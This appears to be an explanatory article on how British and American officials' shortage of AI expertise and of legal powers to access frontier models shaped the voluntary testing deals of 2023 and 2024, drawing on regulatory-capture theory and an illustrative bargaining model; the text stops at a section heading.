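# Government dependence on AI companies for expertise and model access, and its part in the voluntary deals of 2023 and 2024

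## What did governments lack when they began negotiating with AI companies in 2023?

In 2023 and 2024 the British and American governments made voluntary deals with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company could decline a deal or leave it later without breaking any law. Those that joined promised, in varying terms, to share information about their models and to let outsiders test them.

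One explanation for the voluntary deals is that officials had little choice. They could not judge the models, because most of the people able to do so worked for the companies, and they had no clear legal right to demand access. So they offered the companies a friendly tone, a say in future rules or restraint in making them, and hoped for information and early access in return. This explanation treats a shortage of expertise and a shortage of access as one problem. A government can hire experts, but to get access it needs either the companies' consent or a law.

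### Frontier models and how outsiders examine them

A frontier model is one of the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which can do tasks as varied as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting letters. Its developer makes it by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on an enormous body of data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model without the developer. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the weights of their best models private and gave customers access to the models over the internet. Meta, which published weights, was the main exception among the large American companies.

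Researchers usually sort access to a model into levels:

| Level | What a tester can reach |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions in, answers out |
| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words |
| White-box | Also the weights, the architecture and all of the model's internal activity |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, company documents, and "helpful-only" versions that have not learned to refuse requests |

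The labels for levels of access are not quite settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data) as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies it as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a business that runs another company's model and holds the usage logs but not the weights. In that scheme, the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator, who can get more access only if the model's owner cooperates.

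Black-box access has limits. The public product has safeguards, so a tester using it may conclude that a model cannot do something when it is only refusing to. Usage caps can leave testers with too few trials for sound statistics. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also cites evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

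In pre-release testing, people outside the company test a model before it comes out. Because the model isn't yet public, they depend on the developer for even the shallowest level of access.

### People, money and computing power

Britain's shortage of expertise is unusually well documented because the man in charge of fixing it kept publishing staffing figures. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI to build a research team inside the civil service. When Ian Hogarth arrived as its chair in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. He wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) that only one of them was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field.

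Hogarth measured progress in combined years of frontier AI experience. Eleven weeks in, the team had more than 50. By the end of October the figure was 150, according to Hogarth (2023), in *Second progress report*. It is a crude measure, since one senior recruit can move it a good deal and it does not show whether the team could actually test a model. Headcounts are easier to interpret. Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number above 30 in May. (The team has since passed 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute, as it has been known since 2025.)

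In November 2023 ministers made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests models and does research but is not a regulator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out any role for it in release decisions or in certifying models as safe, and acknowledged that its work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee that the institute's budget was about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, some £400 million in all (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). One of his officials said at the same hearing that evaluating frontier models "really only sits in the hands of industry".

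Money was less of a problem than one might expect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, after growth of about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that growth rate, the cost in 2023 would have been very roughly tens of millions. So £100 million was a large sum compared with the cost of a single training run, though a developer pays for many runs, as well as staff and data centres. AISI needed only to test models, which costs far less than training them.

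Britain was also buying computing power. Camrose told the Lords that the government had added £500 million that month to the £900 million it had already committed. But the money was for general government and academic research, and much of it was for machines that did not yet exist. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer to which AISI was to have priority access, had been announced only recently. The government also had no large language model of its own to study. Camrose saw the advantages of one in principle and said ministers were waiting for evidence.

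Expert staff were harder to get, though a determined government could overcome some of the difficulty within months. Hogarth called frontier researchers "some of the hardest people to hire in the world" because of the money going into AI, and he recruited by stressing the importance of the work. In July 2023 one candidate told him that the team might find good people but probably never anyone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024.

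The US government started with a much larger institution but gave it much less money for this work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal measurement laboratory, part of the Commerce Department. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that NIST had a staff of about 3,400 and a budget of just over $1.6 billion in early 2024. Those resources also had to cover atomic clocks, cryptography standards and much other work. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI placed 150 requirements on federal agencies, and industry sources quoted in Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) thought that NIST carried the heaviest load. In November 2023 the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

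Congress gave the new institute $10 million in fiscal year 2024 but cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Britain had promised AISI roughly eight times as much a year. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee that the agency was spending $6 million on the institute by May 2024. FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024) quotes her as saying it would be "very, very tough" to continue developing guidelines and evaluating models without more money. *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reports from the same hearing that the agency had frozen hiring and taken on fewer students and postdocs.

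AI work had to compete with building repairs for NIST's funding. In written testimony, *Examining NIST’s Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, Locascio (2024) asked for $50 million for the executive order and the institute, and $311.5 million to repair buildings. About 63 percent of NIST's research facilities fell short of federal standards, and leaking roofs had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. An agency head asking for money has reason to emphasize hardship, and Locascio also told the committee that NIST would meet every deadline in the order. The hiring freeze and the $6 million are stronger evidence that NIST was short of resources.

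The federal government also hired people for AI work outside NIST. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI under Biden, recalled in a late 2025 interview (ChinaTalk, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*) that the administration hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity in AI policy. They went to many different agencies, and his figure does not show how many of them could test a frontier model.

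### Why the gap arose

Buchanan's own explanation begins with funding. He describes AI as a revolutionary technology, "probably the first one since the railroad", that comes almost entirely from private companies. Private firms may have done much of the work on nuclear weapons and space, but the government was "cutting the check".

*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) explains why private investors, rather than governments, funded AI's growth. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight had no immediate commercial use, so governments had to fund them. AI companies quickly found paying customers, and investors funded them on a scale that would once have required a state. AI also ran on cloud computing, which private firms had already mastered. Public money supported the underlying science, and still does, but it did not pay for scaling up, which means training ever larger models with ever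 more computing power.

A government that funds a technology tends to learn about it along the way, because it employs engineers to supervise the work and its contracts can give it a right to see the results. When negotiations began in 2023, nobody in government had supervised the training of a frontier model, and governments had no contract that gave them a right to see the results.

The article discloses that Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic, and he and Collins argue for closer ties between industry and the state. Their case is stronger if government is uninformed. Still, the history they give is hard to dispute, and it explains well the position governments were in at the start of 2023.

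The British government went from one AI researcher to more than thirty in under a year once ministers decided to pay for them, which suggests that it could have begun earlier. An expert AI Council had advised the government until ministers disbanded it in 2023, amid suggestions that it had failed to alert them to what was coming. One of its members, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, told the Lords committee that the council had written to the responsible minister in 2022. Camrose accepted that the council had not failed, and blamed a structure built around quarterly meetings. Meeting that rarely, the council could give advice but could not test models.

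### What testing can reveal and what only the developer knows

If the government had hired its thirty researchers a year sooner, they could have learned a good deal from models already on the market, since testing these takes skill and time but no confidential company information. In April 2024 AISI tested several publicly available models and found that they could provide knowledge with both harmful and useful applications. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals, bypassed their safeguards.

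Governments did have some expertise that the companies lacked and wanted. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require classified knowledge, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments could run such evaluations.

Other facts about a model never show up in its answers. Bengio and colleagues list what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: which data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on the company's internal tests. Filtering the training data can keep dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, out of a model. An outside tester may see that a model answers questions about these threats badly, but would need the company's records to know whether the company had filtered the data or only trained the model to refuse. Companies have legitimate reasons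 for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide unlicensed use of copyrighted work.

Almost no one can afford to rebuild a model to check the developer's account of it. The British government conceded in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that outsiders were "unable to verify the results".

Developers also have unreleased models, some of them more capable than anything on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes companies using such models for their own AI research while policymakers know little about what the models can do or how the companies control them. Even skilled testers cannot evaluate a model without access to it, and they may not know it exists.

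Even the companies did not know some of what officials most wanted to know. As late as 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that researchers could not reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and that good test results did not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Full access to a developer's files in 2023 could have given officials the best evidence available, but not proof that a model was safe.

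The lack of access was harder to fix than the lack of expertise. Even a first-rate government team in the summer of 2023 would have needed the developers' consent, or a law, to see training records or test a model before release.

### The deals

- **July 2023, White House commitments.** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary promises to the Biden administration, among them independent safety testing. The US institute did not yet exist.
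- **November 2023, Bletchley Park.** At a summit in England, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, by Hogarth's count. Both governments announced their institutes that same month.
- **May 2024, Seoul.** Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together.
- **August 2024, US testing agreements.** OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release.

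## Could officials have forced companies to open their models?

The companies joined these deals voluntarily, but the governments may still have had legal powers they chose not to use. A law can give officials one of the following powers over a model without giving them another: to require the company to tell them about it, to test it themselves before release, to inspect its weights and the company's internal records, or to block its release.

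| Power in 2023 and 2024 | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Yes, under a defence law that officials first used on frontier developers in January 2024 | Only for purposes such as competition or data protection |
| To test before release | No clear power | No |
| To inspect weights and internal records | Arguable under the same defence law, but officials never tried it | Only what bears on, say, a competition or data protection case |
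| To stop a release | No general power | No general power, though the data protection regulator could halt unlawful use of personal data |

### The Defense Production Act and Executive Order 14110

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer industry towards military needs. Section 705 of the act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president demand information from any person or company and inspect their "books, records, and other writings, premises or property".

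The government can use this power only if the demand serves the administration of the Act, an official has defined its scope and purpose beforehand, and the government has made sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The prison term would matter more to a frontier developer's executives than the fine, which the company could easily pay.

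Officials mostly use section 705 to survey defence suppliers, according to *Statement of Luke A. Nicastro* (2024), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee. The Commerce Department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations by a chip), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

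Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed, so they would take longer.

Under the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report:

- training that was under way or planned, and the security around it;
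- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

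The reporting section required companies to give officials information about their models, but not access to them. A company had to say who held a model's weights and report the results of its own tests, but it did not have to share the weights or let officials run their own tests. The section also did not plainly require companies to test anything, so a company that had tested little would have had little to report.

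On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had used the Act to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results.

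In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to turn the survey into a standing duty. It would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company notifies Commerce of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large cluster, that it plans for the next six months.
2. Commerce replies with questions about training, weights and red-team results, and about anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security.
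3. The company has 30 days to answer, and seven more for any follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row, after which it can stop.

The open-ended part of the second step could have given officials a good deal of information, because it let them ask about matters that the order never listed. But few companies would have had to answer. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2024), Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that 10^26 operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had needed for training. So in 2024 the duty was mostly a way to get early warning of the next generation of models.

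President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. His own order on frontier models, signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary review instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

### Was the reporting duty lawful?

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, quickly called the order's use of the Act "unprecedented" and requested government records about it on 14 November 2023. At a House hearing in March 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024), the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson argued that the president had no authority to impose these duties on private companies. He objected that the government would be monitoring a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

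*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, makes the most detailed case against the order. Mehra points out that the president may use Section 705 only to administer the rest of the Act, which is about securing goods and services for national defence, even though the section looks almost unlimited. AI was not in short supply, and the order dwelt on harms such as fraud, bias and lost jobs. She also thinks a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges look for clear wording from Congress before accepting that it gave the executive a decision of great economic or political importance.

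One weakness in this argument is that the language about fraud and bias comes from the order's opening statement of purpose, while the section that created the reporting duty refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. Commerce also explained the link to defence in its proposed rule. It said manufacturers were already building AI into military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity tools, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and hard to attack.

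The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while the order was in force, calls the critics' main public arguments "legally dubious" but acknowledges that the order was unusual. Earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas AI companies would have to keep reporting indefinitely, and in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners.

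No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. The January survey was probably the legally safest part of the order, because it was most like what Commerce had done before. The quarterly reports would have been easier to challenge. Even Mehra thought judges would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. So a narrow demand for information had a fairly good legal basis, which had existed since well before 2023.

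### Could the Act have reached the models themselves?

An ambitious government lawyer could have argued that Section 705 entitled inspectors to examine a model's weights, since it covers inspection as well as reports and weights are arguably a company's property. Testing would have been harder to justify. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, officials have to run it, often for weeks and with its safeguards removed, which goes well beyond reading a company's books.

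Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered whether the Trump administration could make companies submit models for vetting, and concluded that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". They regard the part of the Act that contains section 705 as a set of administrative provisions, never meant to carry a programme of that size. (They also describe Biden's order as having required testing, which overstates it.)

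Title I of the Act is more forceful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that it lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and perhaps also force a company to accept a contract or control how the company distributes its services. Priority orders are routine in defence purchasing. The other two powers are largely untested, and presidents have barely used the power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War.

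Title I would have been an awkward way to require pre-release testing in any case. By default, companies may reject an order for an item they do not supply, and an unreleased model is almost by definition such an item. Commerce can override that default, but it would then have been asking a court to accept a new use of a power officials had hardly ever used.

Stopping a release would have been even harder. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. One obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software, because the rules restrained speech in advance. Model weights may get less protection than source code, since humans can't read them, but the law is unsettled.

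The government could also have made testing a condition of federal contracts, and the institute thinks courts would probably have allowed this. A company could have avoided the condition by giving up the contract, so this too would have been a bargain, though one in which the government offered money.

### Consumer, competition and data protection law

Other authorities had strong powers to demand information, but for narrower purposes.

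The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can study an industry under Section 6(b) of its founding act and require companies to hand over confidential business information, even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power on OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to examine the big technology companies' investments in AI developers. It had already opened a consumer protection investigation into OpenAI in July 2023, requiring the company to answer a long list of questions that included how it assessed risks before releasing a model.

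So an American agency was demanding safety information from a frontier developer in the same month that the White House announced its voluntary commitments. But the FTC was asking for answers and documents, not access to the model. It can also act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and some past settlements required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. However, it works case by case and has to show that a practice harms consumers or is likely to. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the FTC has little experience with dangers such as weapons development.

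Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can require documents when it suspects a company of breaking competition law, reviews a merger or formally studies a market. Its 2023 review of foundation models was less formal and relied on companies' cooperation. The CMA could have opened a formal market study and compelled companies to answer questions about competition, but not about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

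The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could go further before a release, because developers may train on personal data long before they have a product to sell. It can demand information, enter premises, examine equipment and watch how a company processes data, and it can order the company to stop. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. If the notice had become final, Snap might have had to withdraw the chatbot in Britain until it had properly assessed the privacy risks. Snap improved its assessment, and the office closed the case in 2024.

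Italy's regulator had gone further, using the European law on which Britain's is based. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

These cases show that a regulator could take a frontier product off the market, at least for a time. But the regulators acted on privacy grounds against products already in use. British officials could not have used data protection law to find out whether a company's next model could help design a pathogen. British law also restricts what both authorities may share with the rest of government, so neither could simply have collected a developer's files for AISI.

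### What Britain would have needed to legislate

AISI was part of a government department and had no legal powers of its own. To give it, or a new regulator, a right to examine frontier models, Parliament would have had to pass an act that settled several things:

- which models it covered, perhaps with a computing threshold like the American one;
- when a developer had to tell the government about a new model;
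- what access testers would get, including versions with fewer safeguards, and whether they could inspect weights and records;
- how to protect trade secrets;
- what would happen to a company that refused.

The last of these would have been the hardest to write. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models in the United States, so a British inspector could not simply visit the data centre. Britain would have had to rely on fines or market bans, and a company might have preferred to release its model in Britain late or not at all.

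Still, ministers had a recent precedent in the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. The act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require online platforms to carry out tests and to show it remotely how their algorithms work. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also includes a power to evaluate general-purpose models. Parliament could have given AISI similar powers, and a British government with a majority faces no equivalent of the First Amendment. But legislation would have taken time. Ministers published the first draft of the online safety bill in May 2021, nearly two and a half years before it passed.

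Britain's Conservative government at first chose not to legislate. Labour, which won the July 2024 election, had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Haven, 2024, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*).

### How far the premise holds

British officials had almost no legal right to examine frontier models. In the United States, an existing law already allowed the White House to demand information from AI companies when it negotiated their voluntary commitments in July 2023, but it did not use that law on them until six months later.

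The testing agreements of August 2024 are good evidence of the limits of the US government's power. OpenAI and Anthropic signed them seven months after the Commerce Department sent out its compulsory survey. By then the government could require reports on the largest training runs, but it still needed the companies' consent to test their models before release. Haven notes that the announcement of the agreements specified no enforcement mechanism and no consequences for a company that disregarded the test results.

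## Why would a government that lacks information bargain instead of giving orders?

The White House negotiated with AI companies in July 2023 even though it already had a law it could use to demand information from them, so a lack of legal power can't be the only reason to bargain. Research on other industries, including tobacco and finance, suggests that an official who knows far less than a company can often learn more by bargaining than by giving orders, but may end up relying on the company.

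### What officials can't get by giving orders

In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) studied how regulators get information from firms that would rather not share it. Their premise is that a firm nearly always knows more than the government about the dangers of its products and the cost of reducing them, because it learns these things in the course of business.

Government scientists can try to work out the same facts themselves, but this is slow and may fail. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to regulate tobacco and asked one of its laboratories to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. The laboratory repeated its tests hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The FDA learned far more from people in the industry and from the companies' patent applications.

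An order to disclose applies to every firm, including those with bad news to report. But companies dislike such orders, and under American law agencies need approval from the president's budget office before asking more than ten companies the same questions. Officials also have to know what to ask for, since a firm that receives a subpoena rarely volunteers anything else. David Kessler, who ran the FDA during its tobacco investigation, recalled that "when the company gave us answers, we had no way to challenge them".

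Incomplete answers are hard to detect. American law required chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for failing to report. When the agency offered an amnesty, companies handed over 11,000 old studies they had not disclosed. Some companies said the rules had been unclear.

A cooperative firm can answer follow-up questions, explain the background and look for information that officials did not think to request. Coglianese and colleagues therefore advise regulators to try persuasion first, partly because an order creates hostility that is hard to undo. They recommend turning to orders sooner if a problem is urgent or no firm is likely to cooperate, and using them to confirm what officials already know.

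The advice to bargain seems to suit frontier models. A law could require a developer to give government testers access, but the testers would still want its engineers to explain an odd result or tell them about a version of the model unknown outside the company.

### Why a company might agree

An industry as a whole usually gains from silence, because one firm's disclosure helps the regulator write rules for all of them. Coglianese and colleagues use a simple game to show how the silence can break. Two firms each decide whether to talk to the regulator:

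- If both keep quiet, each gets 10.
- If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.
- If both talk, each gets 6.

Neither firm has a reason to talk if it trusts the other to keep quiet. But suppose one of them would get 11 by talking alone, perhaps because it already has a safer product and new rules would mostly burden its rival. That firm will talk whatever the other does. The rival expects this, so it talks too.

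Something like this happened in the 1970s, when aerosol makers were resisting a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a few of its aerosols. Its announcement that it would stop using them entirely showed officials that a ban was feasible.

A regulator can also create such a situation. If talking alone would bring a firm 9, a favour worth another 2 is enough to make it talk. The favour can be small, such as early word of the agency's plans or an invitation to an important meeting, or as large as a rule written to suit the firm. So the goodwill that governments offered AI companies in 2023 was a fairly ordinary regulatory tool.

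Requests for information work better when the government can also threaten to regulate. A firm that expects a new rule whether or not it helps may disclose what it knows in the hope of getting a more sensible one. The FDA, for example, had no right to inspect cigarette factories, and nobody on the team writing its tobacco rule had ever been inside one. Yet the chief executive of Philip Morris agreed to show FDA officials around a factory. Coglianese and colleagues think the company was probably trying to head off regulation or soften it. The threat of regulation seems to have worked even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority over tobacco.

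The theory fits AI least well on this point. A regulator that writes rules can treat helpful firms more leniently than unhelpful ones, but AISI was not a regulator and had no rules to relax. Ministers could threaten to propose a law, but the threat would work only if companies believed they might do it.

Private deals between regulators and firms also carry a risk of favouritism. Coglianese and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a trade-off between bias and ignorance. They argue that secrecy protects firms that talk from retaliation by the rest of the industry, and that firms will supply flattering information under any procedure, public or private. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because critics can challenge a company's claims at a public hearing, while in a private conversation only the official can, and he or she is there because of not knowing the answer.

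They recommend comparing several sources and suggest releasing records of private contacts after three to five years. Comparing sources is harder when few people outside the industry know the subject. Firms that volunteer may also differ from the rest, so officials who see only the most willing developers could form too favorable a view of the industry.

### When officials can learn only from the company

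Some industries are so complex that officials struggle to find anyone independent who can check a company's account. McCarty's chapter *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013) begins with the debate over financial reform after the crisis of 2007, when the winning proposal kept the industry's basic structure and relied on stronger regulators. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter explain why McCarty thinks stronger regulators may not be enough. Even honest, public-spirited officials may make policy that favours the industry, because they need its specialized information and lack the expertise to interpret it.

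McCarty later turned the argument into a formal model, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The model has two main results:

- The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wants.
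- If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use the work against it.

The second result suggests that an AI developer that expects strict rules may run fewer safety tests, because any bad result could help officials justify another rule. The reporting duty in President Biden's executive order left room for this, since it covered test results but did not plainly require tests. If the model is right, officials who seem sympathetic will have more testing to learn from, but in exchange they will adopt policies closer to what the company wants.

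*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reserves the word "capture" for cases where there is evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause at least part of it. By this standard, a government that gives companies good terms out of ignorance is not captured merely because the companies benefit. Many people use the word more broadly, for a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees, and would apply it here. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, rules serve the public less well than they could but still better than no rules at all.

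McCarty argues that regulating complex industries can still be worthwhile, because an outcome that favours the industry may sometimes be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation. He recommends giving regulators careers and training that depend less on the industry. Moss and Carpenter add that dividing the work among several agencies, a familiar remedy for collusion, could make matters worse here, since each agency might have less capacity and rely more on insiders.

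The argument assumes that officials can get the information they need only from companies. Moss and Carpenter cite medicines as an exception. The assumption is about half true for AI. AISI could test models already on the market without the developers' help, but it depended almost entirely on developers for training records and access to unreleased models.

More information does not always help, either. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, by Hakenes and Schnabel, models banks that search for arguments against tighter rules. The more sophisticated banks find arguments that the regulator can't follow, and the regulator accepts them anyway because admitting confusion would hurt its reputation. An AI company could overwhelm inexperienced officials in the same way, even while cooperating fully.

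### Expertise in exchange for a hearing

Companies also want something from this trade. Bouwen treats lobbying as a market in *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (2002) and in a 2001 working paper with almost the same title. European institutions need information they lack, and business groups that can supply it get access to officials in return. Bouwen calls such information, which includes expert knowledge, an "access good".

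"Access" here means a company's access to officials. In 2023 governments could offer it in return for model access, meaning officials' access to a model.

The theory assumes that officials need the information badly enough to give something for it, and that they can't easily get it elsewhere. A government that hires its own researchers, or can turn to universities, has less reason to give a company access to its officials. Officials also have to recognize good information, which is difficult for those who need it most. They may also listen to a company without doing what it wants.

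Bouwen (2004) tested the theory on the European Parliament, using 14 exploratory interviews and 27 more structured ones. Individual companies had much less access than European and national associations. So detailed knowledge of a product does not always get a company access. Members of a parliament may care more about what a whole industry or country wants. A ministry trying to understand a new technology probably has more use for what a single company knows.

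### A bargain with invented numbers

All three theories suggest that a government's need for information can cost it something. How much it pays should depend on what each side could do without a deal, which economists call its outside option. A small example makes this easier to see. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

Suppose early access to a company's next model is worth 10 points to a government. Giving access leaves the company 2 points worse off, even after counting any benefit it gets from the government's testing. In return, the government makes a concession, such as holding off on a new rule, that moves g points of value from the government to the company. The government ends up with 10 − g points and the company with g − 2.

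Each side's gain from the deal is what it ends up with minus its outside option. Suppose the two sides settle on the g that gives them equal gains, a common assumption in bargaining theory. If the government's outside option is G and the company's is C, then:

10 − g − G = g − 2 − C

g = (12 − G + C) / 2

| Case | Government's outside option | Company's outside option | Concession g | Government ends with | Company ends with |
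|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No alternative to a deal | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| (b) Government can test released models well | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| (c) Law allows forced access | 7 | −5 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| (d) Government relies on access | −3 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

In case (a), neither side gets anything without a deal. The government gives up 6 of the 10 points that access is worth to it.

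In case (b) the government has skilled testers who can learn things worth 5 by examining models after release. It still gains from early access but needs it less, so it concedes only 3.5. If its own testing were worth more than 8, no concession could make both sides better off, and the government would stop bargaining.

Case (c) adds a law. Forced access is worth only 7 to the government, because a company under orders helps less than a willing one, and it costs the company 5 in lawyers, disruption and lost control over the terms. Both sides would rather cooperate. The government gets 10 instead of 7 and the company loses 2 instead of 5, so cooperation continues with no concession at all. A legal power can therefore change a deal a great deal even if officials never use it. (So can the threat of legislation: if both sides saw an even chance of such a law, g would be 3.)

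The law in case (c) lowers g by improving the government's outside option and worsening the company's. The first change alone would lower g from 6 to 2.5, and the second brings it down to 0. Hiring experts improves only the government's outside option.

In case (d) the government has come to rely on early access, and losing that access would leave it 3 worse off. It might have built a testing programme around access, or promised the public that it would check new models before release. The company can then ask for 7.5.

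The government in case (d) also gains more from the deal than the one in case (a), 5.5 points compared with 4, because its alternative is so bad. So when officials truthfully say they would be much worse off without a deal, this may be a sign of a weak bargaining position.

### Does cooperation teach a government or make it reliant?

Both governments began 2023 close to case (a) when it came to testing unreleased models. Cooperation could have moved them in either direction.

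By testing models for months under a voluntary deal, officials could learn which questions to ask, how to tell a refusal from a real lack of ability, and what a developer's records should contain. They could use much of this knowledge on released models without anyone's permission, which would move them towards case (b). It could also help them write a better law, and so reach case (c). Coglianese and colleagues note that regulators often learn from informal conversations what to demand later in a subpoena.

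But the same months of work could make them reliant. An institute may design its tests around special access, or hire people whose jobs depend on it. Ministers may point to the testing as proof that they have AI under control. If a company then threatened to withdraw, the government would risk losing more than one set of results, and it would have moved towards case (d).

A government's technical staff and its demand for model access can grow at the same time. Suppose its own testing brings it 5 but losing access would set it back 3. Its outside option is then 2, and it concedes 5, slightly less than when it started. The size of the concession depends on the balance between the two, so neither change determines it alone.

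A better test of reliance is what the government could still do if a company stopped cooperating. Having skills that work on any model suggests that the government has learned, but it probably still relies on the company if its tools and programmes would lie idle. The size of a government's concessions is harder to interpret, because officials may hold off on a rule to attract investment or because they think the rule is a bad one.

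### What the example leaves out
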